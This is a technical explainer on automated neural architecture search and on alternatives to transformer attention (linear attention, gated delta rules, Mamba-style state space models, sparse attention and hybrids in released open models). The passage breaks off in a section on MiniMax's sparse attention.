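# AI-designed replacements for the transformer: what automated architecture search has achieved and what risks it raises

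## What is an architecture, and what would it mean to replace the transformer?

The transformer is a design for neural networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it is now the basis of nearly all large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its central operation, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text.

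People designed the transformer and most of its rivals, but for some years researchers have also used software to do part of the design work. They first used search algorithms that picked from a set of parts, and more recently language-model agents, which write code, run experiments and use the results in their next step. If such a system found an architecture clearly better than the transformer, AI could become cheaper or more capable rather quickly, and companies might end up running networks whose design no person had thought through. How close anyone is to finding one depends a good deal on what counts as a replacement.

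### Architecture, weights and recipe

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its architecture is the fixed plan of that calculation, which programmers write as code. The plan specifies how many layers there are, which operation each one performs and how they connect. It doesn't set the values of the weights, which are billions of numbers used in the calculation. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network predicts its training text well. The training recipe is everything that governs this process, including the choice and amount of text, the optimisation algorithm and the size of each adjustment.

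An architecture without trained weights is a fairly short program that outputs gibberish, and the same architecture trained with two different recipes gives two models of different quality. It is therefore easy to credit the architecture for gains that came from the recipe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models did not deviate significantly in architecture from the two earlier Llama generations, and that the gains came mainly from better and more varied data and from more training. So a claim that a new architecture beats the transformer means little unless both networks were trained with the same recipe. Automated research can also improve the recipe without changing the architecture. In *ASI-Evolve* (2026), researchers gave one automated system the separate tasks of designing an architecture, preparing training data and designing a training algorithm, and only the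 first of these could produce a replacement for the transformer.

### Inside one transformer layer

For example, the smallest Llama 3 model, which has about 8 billion weights, first turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, which have the same structure but different weights. After the last layer, one more matrix of weights converts the final vector into a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

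Each layer adds to a token's vector and never overwrites it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. They describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does two things to the stream x:

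x ← x + Attention(x)

x ← x + FFN(x)

FFN stands for the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector (14,336 numbers in this model), applies a simple function to every entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 4,096 numbers. In the 2017 version, FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights and the max sets negative entries to zero. Llama 3 uses a somewhat more complicated function.

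That leaves attention as the only place in the layer where information passes from one token to another. The attention block multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce three shorter vectors, which Vaswani and colleagues named the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys settle which tokens the block takes information from, and values are the information it takes. The formula is:

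Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each token. The superscript T means that K is transposed, so its rows become columns and QKᵀ is a square table of scores. The score in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query and token j's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when the two vectors point the same way. Each key has dₖ entries, here 128. If the entries of a query and a key were independent with variance 1, their dot product would have variance dₖ, so long keys would produce extreme scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores stall learning, so they divide the scores by √dₖ to prevent them.

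Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the weights by V then gives every token a weighted average of the values. In a language model, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the model cannot copy from text it has not yet produced.

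A layer runs many copies of this operation in parallel. The copies are called heads, and each has its own weights. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads in each layer, but to save memory, every four of them share one set of keys and values, which leaves 8 key-value heads.

### What attention costs

The score table has a row and a column for every token, so the work of filling it grows with the square of the text's length. The mask makes half the table unnecessary, but a text of 1,000 tokens still needs about half a million scores in each head of each layer, and a text of 131,072 tokens (a common limit, usually written 128K) needs about 8.6 billion.

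For short texts this hardly matters. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention takes less computation than a recurrent layer, the older design that works through a text one token after another, as long as the text has fewer tokens than the vector has entries. That was nearly always true of the sentences they were translating. It stopped being true when people began to feed whole books and code repositories to language models. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, counts the operations needed to produce one token as roughly

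2P + 4 · L · n_q · d_h · s

where P is the number of weights, L the number of layers, n_q the number of query heads in each layer, d_h the width of a head and s the number of tokens so far. For the 8-billion-weight model the first term is 16 billion operations at any length. The second is about 524,000 times s. It catches up with the first at around 30,000 tokens, and at 131,072 tokens it is more than four times as large.

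Memory is the other cost, and often the more pressing one. To produce the next token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them every time would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. With 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128, and 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), one token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A text of 131,072 tokens therefore takes 16 GiB. That is about as much memory as all the weights of the model take up, and without the sharing of keys and values between heads it would be 64 GiB.

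The comparison with the weights understates the burden of the cache. A server reads the weights once per step and applies them to every conversation it is handling, but each conversation has its own cache, which the server must read in full for every new token. Singh calculates that for this model, cache traffic overtakes weight traffic at about 122,500 tokens when the server handles one conversation, but at only 3,800 tokens when it handles 32 at once. These figures come from formulas, not measurements on real servers, but the arithmetic is simple enough that the trend is hard to dispute.

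Components that keep information about earlier text in a state of fixed size are therefore appealing. Their drawback, as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, is that the model can no longer look up an individual past token directly.

### How a machine searches for an architecture

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of architectures. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides it into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can reach, the search method determines which of them to try next, and a scoring method estimates how good each candidate is. This division applies to the newest agents about as well as it did to the systems of 2018.

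White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in their own *Neural Architecture Search*, write the whole problem in one line:

minimise L_val(w\*(a), a) over all a in A, where w\*(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a)

Here A is the search space, a is one architecture in it, and w is a setting of its weights. L_train is the error on the training data, and L_val is the error on data held back from training. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the best weights w\*(a) for one architecture. The outer problem compares architectures after each has been trained. The dataset and the rest of the training recipe stay the same throughout, so that differences in the results can be attributed to the architecture.

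If each layer of a 32-layer model can be either attention or one alternative, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible architectures, and that is about as small as an interesting search space gets. Nobody can train them all, so a search method has to select which ones to try. It might sample at random, make small changes to the best designs so far (evolution), train a second network to propose candidates (reinforcement learning), or prompt a language model for ideas. Even a few hundred full training runs of a large model would cost too much, so researchers usually score candidates with a proxy, a small training run that they hope will predict how the design would perform at full size. The prediction may be wrong, because a design that outperforms others with a few million weights can do worse than them with several billion.

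Most of the human judgement in architecture search goes into designing the search space. Elsken and colleagues warned that building prior knowledge into the space makes the search easier but may keep it from finding building blocks people don't already know. White and colleagues add that a large space of primitive operations leaves room for something new, but the search has to run longer to find it. A claim that a machine has discovered an architecture is therefore hard to judge without knowing what people put in the search space.

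### Four degrees of change

People use "replacing the transformer" for at least four things:

1. Tuning sizes. The operations and the connections between them stay the same, and only numbers change: how many layers, how wide, how many heads. White and colleagues remark that, strictly speaking, a search of this sort could go by the name of hyperparameter tuning instead of NAS.
2. Rearranging known components. Every building block already exists in the literature, and the novelty lies in the layout, meaning which blocks the design uses, in what order and in what proportion.
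3. Inventing a component. At least one block computes something that no published block computes.
4. Removing attention altogether. No layer keeps the keys and values of past tokens for later lookup. Linear attention, a family of components with a fixed-size state, counts as removal in spite of its name.

In the worked example, halving the number of key-value heads from 8 to 4 is a change of size, and it cuts the cache from 16 GiB to 8 GiB. Rearranging the layers can save more. *Minima-KV* (2026) describes Qwen3.6-27B, whose 64 layers are arranged in 16 groups, each with three layers of a linear-attention component called Gated DeltaNet followed by one layer of full attention. Only the 16 full-attention layers add to the cache, so at 131,072 tokens it takes 8 GiB, while 64 full-attention layers of the same shape would need 32 GiB. But the cache still grows with every token, and the model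 can still look up any earlier token through the full-attention layers. The cache stops growing only when no layer uses full attention. Designers can achieve this by removing attention or by letting each layer attend only to a window of the most recent tokens. According to the *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), the window holds the cache at a fixed size, though the model can't look up older tokens directly.

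It is debatable whether a model like that is still a transformer, since three quarters of its attention layers are gone. On this scale it is a rearrangement. The distinction matters because the lookup in the remaining attention layers may do work that the other layers cannot. Tan and colleagues compared 11 high-performing models with published weights and found that explicit retrieval of past tokens persisted among them.

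The four degrees are not strictly cumulative. An engineer can remove attention without inventing anything, by stacking published recurrent components, and a newly invented component can sit next to ordinary attention. Less inventive changes are also not always less important. Attention existed before 2017, mostly as an addition to recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues contributed new details, such as the scaling by √dₖ and the parallel heads, but their boldest step was to remove recurrence and build the network on attention alone.

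The line between rearranging and inventing is the hardest one to draw. According to the review of earlier work in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), linear attention designs differ mainly in what information they store in the state, how they revise it and how they retrieve it, and each new design changes only one or two of these choices. A sceptic could therefore call almost any of them a rearrangement. A workable test is to call a layer a rearrangement if someone could build it by connecting published blocks without changing the equations inside them, and an invention, however small, if its rule for updating or reading the state is new.

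Claims in the field often sound higher on this scale than they are. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, reported that their automated system had discovered 105 "state-of-the-art architectures". The researchers had applied the system to linear attention, so they had excluded full attention before the search began. They therefore claim to have invented components within that one family, not 105 replacements for the transformer.

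## How do the main alternatives to attention work?

Linear attention, the family that Xu and colleagues' system searched, makes a small change to the attention formula that turns attention into a fixed-size memory with a rule for updating it. Most of the other alternatives are also fixed-size memories, but with different update rules.

### From attention to a running sum

Leaving out the √dₖ, full attention gives a token with query q the output

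o = Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

where the sums run over all the tokens so far. The exponential is the reason for the KV cache. Nobody can compute exp(q·kᵢ) before there is a q, so the software has to keep every key and value until then. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a dot product φ(q)·φ(kᵢ), where φ is a simple function that transforms each vector separately and keeps its entries positive. Later designs mostly drop φ, and many drop the denominator as well, which leaves

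o = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀq) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The last step only moves the brackets, but the query now stands outside the sum. What remains inside is a matrix S, which the software can build up as the text comes in:

S ← S + v kᵀ (update)

o = S q (read)

The layer can throw k and v away after each update. This makes it recurrent, which explains the paper's title (an RNN is a recurrent neural network).

With keys and values of 128 numbers, S is a 128 × 128 matrix regardless of the text's length. If every head in the 8-billion-weight Llama model had such a state, with 32 heads in each of 32 layers, the states would take 32 MiB in 16-bit numbers. The model's KV cache reaches that size after 256 tokens and is 512 times that size at 131,072 tokens. On very long sequences, Katharopoulos and colleagues measured generation up to 4,000 times faster than with ordinary attention.

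Their tests were on images and speech. On language, plain linear attention falls well short of transformers, according to *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024). One weakness is that its weights are less sharp. Softmax turns scores of 10 and 5 into weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the layer picks out one token almost exclusively. Weights in simple proportion to the scores would be 0.67 and 0.33. The other weakness is in the update.

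### Correcting the memory

The memory S works like a lookup table, except that values stored under the same key are added together. Suppose the values are single numbers and the key k has length 1, so that kᵀk = 1. Storing 3 under k in an empty memory makes S = 3kᵀ, and a read with q = k returns 3kᵀk = 3. Storing 5 under the same key then makes S = 3kᵀ + 5kᵀ = 8kᵀ, so the same read returns 8 instead of either stored value.

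This is a practical problem because text often updates earlier information. For example, a program may set x to 3 and then, ten lines later, set it to 5. Full attention still has both entries in its cache and can give the later one more weight, but linear attention has only their sum.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, replaced the sum with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960:

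S ← S(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and b is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. The rule multiplies out to S ← S + b(v − Sk)kᵀ. Sk is what the memory currently returns for k, so v − Sk is its error, and b sets how much of that error the update corrects. In the example the error is 5 − 3 = 2. With b = 1 the update adds 2kᵀ, so S becomes 5kᵀ and the read returns 5. With b = 0.5 it returns 4.

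The delta rule (a network built on it is called a DeltaNet) changes the entry for one key at a time, so it has no quick way to clear out a memory full of stale material when the subject changes. Other designs do the reverse. They multiply the whole of S by a decay factor α between 0 and 1 at each step, which clears everything at the same rate, useful or not. Yang and colleagues combined the two in Gated DeltaNet:

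S ← α S(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ

Suppose the memory holds 3 under k and 7 under a second key at right angles to k, and the layer then writes 5 under k. With b = 1 and α = 0.5, the four rules give:

| Rule | Update | Read of k | Read of the other key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + v kᵀ | 8 | 7 |
| Linear attention with decay | αS + v kᵀ | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Delta rule | S(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ | 5 | 7 |
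| Gated delta rule | αS(I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ | 5 | 3.5 |

The layer also computes α from the current token. When α is close to 1, the gated rule behaves like the plain delta rule, and when α is close to 0, the gated rule wipes the memory.

None of these rules makes the memory larger. A 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 keys at right angles to each other, so any additional keys must overlap. For example, if 3 is stored under the key (1, 0) and then 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, plain addition returns 6 for the first key instead of 3. The delta rule returns the correct 5 for the second key but 4.92 for the first, because correcting the newer entry altered the older one. Yang and colleagues call this interference a memory collision.

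The models compared each had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. A needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a model can retrieve one item hidden in a long filler text. When the filler was a repetitive synthetic text of about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet found the item 98.8% of the time and a decay-only design 30.4%, because decay had erased it. When the filler was real essays of about 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6% and the decay-only design 56.2%, presumably because DeltaNet has no decay and the essay had filled its memory. Gated DeltaNet scored about 92% in both tests, but dropped to 29.6% when the essays reached 8,000 tokens, twice the length of its training texts.

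An update rule also has to suit the hardware, whether a person or a machine designs it. Graphics processors are fast at large matrix multiplications but slow at long chains of small steps, such as updating S token by token. During training the whole text is available in advance, so the software can split it into chunks, use the attention-like form of the calculation inside each chunk, and pass only S from one chunk to the next. According to Yang and colleagues, DeltaNet drew little interest until 2024, when researchers found an algorithm that fits the delta rule into this scheme.

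### State space models

A second group of researchers arrived at almost the same place from signal processing. A state space model describes a system whose hidden state h changes over time in response to an input x and produces an output y:

dh/dt = A h + B x,  y = Cᵀh

Text comes in steps, so designers convert the equation into an update with a step size Δ. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, give the version in the first two Mamba models as

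h ← exp(ΔA) h + ΔB x,  y = Cᵀh

In S4, an early model of this kind, training sets A, B, C and Δ, which then stay the same for every token. This makes the layer fast to train, but it also means the layer cannot retain a name while ignoring a filler word. *Mamba* (2023) removed this restriction by computing Δ, B and C from the current token, which it calls a selection mechanism. Δ controls both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how heavily it weights the new input. If A is −1, for example, a Δ of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds the new input with weight 0.1, while a Δ of 2 keeps only 14% and adds the new input with weight 2.

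Mamba-2 reduced A to a single number per head, which connected the two lines of research. When a head's input x is a vector instead of a single number, its state is a matrix. With C as the query, B as the key and x as the value, the update is linear attention with decay, the second row of the table. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) worked out the general connection between state space models and variants of attention. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review, describes Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and several others as one type of network with different update rules.

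The simplifications made some tasks harder, such as tracking whether a string of 0s and 1s has so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. A state can track this by changing sign at every 1, but a positive decay factor can only shrink it. Lahoti and colleagues restored the ability in Mamba-3 by letting the update rotate the state by a half turn for each 1 and not at all for each 0. Mamba-3 solved the task perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. Gated DeltaNet can also solve it if b may go up to 2, since b = 2 reverses the sign of a stored entry.

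Mamba-3 also mixes the previous token's input into each update. An optional variant does up to four times as much arithmetic per step in about the same time, because the processor would otherwise be waiting for data from memory. With 1.5 billion weights and identical training, this variant averaged 57.6% on seven standard language benchmarks, against 55.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 55.4% for a transformer. But most questions in benchmarks of this type are short, so they hardly test the weaknesses of a fixed-size memory.

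### Long convolutions and layers that learn during use

In a convolution, the weight a token gets depends only on how far back it is. The output at position i is the sum over j of h[j] · u[i − j], where u is the input and the filter h holds one weight (in practice a vector of weights) for each distance j. A long convolution has a filter as long as the text. The fast Fourier transform algorithm computes it in about N log N steps for N tokens, while attention needs about N². Designs such as Hyena and H3 add gating, which multiplies the result entry by entry with a transformed copy of the input.

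The filter is the weak point because its weights are fixed after training. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that explains what "Hakuna Matata" means and later repeats the phrase. To complete the repetition, the model has to retrieve a word from the earlier explanation, which might be 10 tokens back or 300. Attention finds the word by matching content, whereas a fixed filter needs suitable weights for every distance at which a match might occur.

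Another group of designs extends the delta rule. The memory's error for one token can be written as ½‖Sk − v‖². Reducing this error with one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, gives exactly the delta rule, with b as the step size. S can therefore be seen as the weights of a tiny linear network that trains on the text while the large network is in use. Test-time training layers (TTT) and a design called Titans replace this tiny network with a nonlinear one, which can store more complicated relations between keys and values. According to Yang and colleagues, the training algorithm for linear updates no longer applies to these designs, which work around this by making the nonlinear update only once per chunk.

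### Attention that skips tokens

Sparse attention keeps the softmax, the keys and the values instead of replacing the KV cache with a summary, but it computes only some of the scores. The simplest patterns are fixed in advance, such as a window of recent tokens or every hundredth token. Katharopoulos and colleagues mention two other designs. One, from 2019, needs about N√N scores for N tokens, which for 131,072 tokens is some 47 million instead of 8.6 billion. The other, Reformer, sorts similar keys and queries into the same groups and computes scores only within a group.

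How much memory sparse attention saves depends on how the design chooses tokens. With a sliding window, the software can delete everything older than the window. If the design chooses tokens by content, the model might need any token next, so the full cache has to stay and the design saves only computation.

Selective attention seems to work because it chooses tokens by content. Arora and colleagues took a gated-convolution model with about 360 million weights, added attention to three of its layers, and let only selected tokens use it. Without attention, the model had a perplexity of 11.01 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better). Selecting tokens at random raised it to 12.94. Selecting tokens that had already occurred in the text lowered it to 9.54, and a learned selector that picked 256 positions reached 9.59. A full transformer of the same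 size scored 9.44.

### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that any model with a fixed-size state, whatever its update rule, is limited in how well it can repeat a random string it has read. With D possible tokens, there are Dᴸ strings of length L. After the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state, so a state with M possible settings allows at most M different outputs. The model must therefore fail on at least a fraction 1 − M/Dᴸ of the strings. To be right even half the time, its state needs nearly as many bits as the string.

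A transformer with two layers can provably copy very long strings. In the proof, the model takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the original string, and outputs the token that follows it there. This method can fail only if the sequence occurs more than once in the original.

The theorem sets only a loose practical limit. The 32 MiB of state in the Llama example has enough bits for nearly 16 million tokens, so by this argument alone a linear model could copy a text of that length. In experiments, however, real models don't learn to pack text into their state that efficiently. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights to copy random letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn the task. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as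 soon as the strings got longer, while the best transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters nearly perfectly.

The gap also shows up in models trained on ordinary text. When given a phone book and asked for one person's number, a transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion once the book had 70 or more entries. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size, so average prediction quality did not reveal this weakness.

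A fixed-size state is a much smaller handicap when the model knows what to look for before it reads the text. In a related task, the experimenters gave Mamba the item to find before the text instead of after it, and Mamba handled long inputs perfectly because it only had to remember the item and check for a match. The handicap is serious when the model can't tell in advance which detail it will need, as with a long contract or a code repository.

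*Zoology* estimated how much this matters in everyday text. Arora and colleagues trained 17 models and separated out the tokens that complete a word pair already seen in the same text but rare in training. These made up only 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. The 82% figure applies to H3, Hyena and RWKV (a recurrent design that the researchers treat as a convolution), which all predate Mamba, so it can't be assumed to hold for newer designs.

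### How much newer designs have recovered

Some of the loss was due to poor use of the state. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, varied the state size of six designs and measured recall on lists of key-value pairs. In almost every design, a larger state improved recall, but some designs recalled far more than others with a state of the same size. They also proved that the state any recurrent model needs for this task grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a better design can improve recall at a given state size but can't remove the need for a larger state as the text gets longer.

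Based combines linear attention with exact attention over a window of only 64 tokens. It recovered 90.8% of full attention's accuracy on the synthetic task, but the gap was much larger on a test of extracting facts from documents (FDA). There, Based with 1.35 billion weights scored 24.4%, compared with 12.9% for Mamba and 73.2% for the transformer.

Better update rules have helped too, though by less than synthetic tests suggest. Yang and colleagues averaged scores from six retrieval tests on real text. RetNet, whose decay doesn't depend on the input, scored 22.9%, Mamba-2 29.8%, Gated DeltaNet 30.6% and the transformer 37.0%. In 2026, Lahoti and colleagues still found a wide gap on FDA, a document extraction test, where basic Mamba-3 scored 23.4% and their transformer scored 58.4%.

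Putting some attention back has so far closed the gap. When Lahoti and colleagues replaced one Mamba-3 layer in six with full attention, the FDA score rose to 65.9%, above the transformer's. Yang and colleagues also reported that hybrids with sliding-window attention beat the transformer, scoring up to 40.1% on their six tests. But the window was about 2,000 tokens wide, and they had cut the test texts to the same length. The window layers could therefore attend to the whole text, so the result provides little evidence about recall beyond the window.

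A hybrid can perform worse than the linear model it is based on. In the easiest needle-in-a-haystack test, on texts twice as long as those in training, basic Mamba-3 succeeded 88.2% of the time and its hybrid only 36.2%. The pure transformer scored zero, which Lahoti and colleagues attribute to its method of encoding positions. Adding an extra rescaling step to the hybrid raised its score to 100% but lowered its FDA score to 52.4%, below the transformer's again. Lahoti and colleagues expect linear layers to be used mostly in hybrids, and they describe the behaviour of such mixtures as complex and often unintuitive.

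## How far have the alternatives displaced attention?

Most developers who have moved away from full attention in large models have chosen hybrids, which keep it in only some layers. Several leading open-weight families (models whose trained weights anyone can download) now use full attention in only about a quarter of their layers. Other developers have kept attention in every layer but made it skip or compress most of the text. Models with no attention are mostly small or experimental.

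This record covers only open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their leading models in any detail, so outsiders can't tell whether those models are ordinary transformers, hybrids or something else.

### Hybrids in released models

AI21's Jamba was an early large hybrid. According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (2026), it has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers and three times the throughput (tokens a server handles per second) of Mixtral, a transformer. Dubach describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as the first top-tier hybrid. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention, a pattern Alibaba kept in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6-27B. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers versions of Qwen3.5 with up to 397 billion weights.

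The three-to-one ratio has some experimental support. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared several linear designs at different ratios of linear to full attention layers. General language scores hardly changed with the ratio. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests on long texts, models without full attention scored from 0.1 to 0.35, while a model with only full attention scored about 0.42. At three to one, most of the hybrids came close to or exceeded that score.

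Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, ran a similar test for its Kimi Linear model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a perplexity of 5.77 with full attention in every layer, 5.66 at one to one, 5.65 at three to one and 5.70 at seven to one. These differences are small, so the practical case for three to one is that it does as well as one to one with half as many attention layers, and so half the cache. *What Broke & Why* adds that the Kimi, Qwen and OLMo Hybrid teams settled on this ratio without coordinating. But *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* came out three months before Kimi Linear, so the teams may not have discovered it independently.

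Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, made one of the cleaner comparisons between a hybrid and full attention. Like most large models now, theirs splits the feed-forward block into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them, so it uses only 3 billion of its 48 billion weights per token. This mixture-of-experts design is separate from attention, but developers often change both at once, which makes gains hard to attribute. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training a full-attention version with the same recipe. The hybrid did better on every task evaluated, and its cache was up to 75% smaller, as the three-to-one layout implies. With a text of 1 million tokens, it generated up to six times as fast. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) gives the times as 1.84 milliseconds per token for Kimi Linear and 11.48 for full attention.

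The linear component in this model, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), is a version of Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay factor for each entry of the key, so it can forget some things faster than others. Some evidence for KDA now comes from outside Moonshot. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points when KDA replaced Gated DeltaNet in test models of 5 to 15 billion weights. The team adopted KDA for its newer model, again at a ratio of three to one.

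Moonshot then used KDA in a far larger model, Kimi K3. Kimi's July 2026 announcement describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights that can take in 1 million tokens. According to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, the model has three KDA layers for each attention layer and uses 104 billion weights for each token. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that it scored 57 at launch on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So a network that consists mostly of linear attention can come close to the best closed models.

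It is much less clear how far K3's architecture explains its quality. Moonshot claims 2.5 times as much improvement per unit of computing power as in its previous model, but it credits several changes together, including better data and a sparser mixture of experts. Another of the changes, Attention Residuals, affects the residual stream. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes K3's 93 layers as forming eight blocks, with each layer weighing up to nine vectors from different depths instead of reading a single running total. K3 may also owe some of its quality to training on the outputs of stronger models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* noted that it lagged well behind the frontier in cybersecurity and mathematics, which could be a sign of such training.

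NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use even less attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes them as mainly Mamba-2 and expert layers, with "a select few" attention layers to route information between any two tokens with high fidelity. The family ranges from 31.6 billion weights in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) to 550 billion in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a newer version with 120 billion weights has 2.34 times the throughput of a Qwen3.5 model of similar size. This is little evidence of how hybrids compare with transformers, because Qwen3.5 is a hybrid too. Changes other than architecture can also have a large effect on speed. In the same serving tests, storing numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 made Nemotron 2.43 times as fast.

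### MiniMax goes back to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese company, switched from hybrids to full attention. MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with a linear component called Lightning Attention, as did the model described in June 2025 in *MiniMax-M1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). The company's next model, M2, came out that October with full attention in all 62 layers.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, wrote in the blog post *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hardest problem was evaluation. Small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several pieces of information. MiniMax then built proxy tests that took less compute to measure this weakness, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether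 those tests would still predict real performance at the next scale up, or whether the model had other, untested weaknesses. Any search that scores its candidates with proxies has the same problem.

Sun's other reasons were about engineering. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding errors, and MiniMax had run into serious precision problems while training M1. Many linear designs also leave the processor idle while data arrives from memory, even in training. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but the software to achieve this in practice was immature. Sun thought these problems could be solved.

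MiniMax also tried a hybrid with sliding windows, and here it published numbers. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares it with full attention at M2's scale:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Word extraction, 32K tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Word extraction, 128K tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
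| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecom (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The first three rows come from pretraining, and the last three from models with further training on example answers. On short texts the two designs perform about equally, and the windows sometimes do better. The windows fall behind mostly on long texts, which matter a lot for agents that work through hundreds of steps.

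This table covers only sliding windows, so it is not evidence about linear attention. It may also understate how well windows can work, because MiniMax converted a model that had begun training with full attention, and Sun reports that the heads that look up earlier tokens form early and hardly change afterwards. In Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, a hybrid with sliding windows matched or beat full attention once each head had a learned "sink" that let it ignore all the tokens in its window. Sun had said that sinks did not cause MiniMax's trouble, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

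The ratio of linear to attention layers may have contributed to the problems of the earlier linear hybrids. *INTERLEAVED ATTENTION*, a comparison on a personal website, reports that MiniMax-01 used seven linear layers for each attention layer, a ratio that did slightly worse than three to one in Moonshot's tests. MiniMax hadn't given up on more efficient attention, as tscholak (2025), a developer of hybrids, pointed out in the post *Trouble in LA LA Land* when others concluded that it had. Sun had written that the company was still working on it, and MiniMax's next major model, M3, used a different approach.

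### Sparse attention at scale

M3 uses the sparse attention method described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The software divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token. It then selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token. Ordinary attention runs only on these blocks, so it covers at most 2,048 tokens even if the text has a million.

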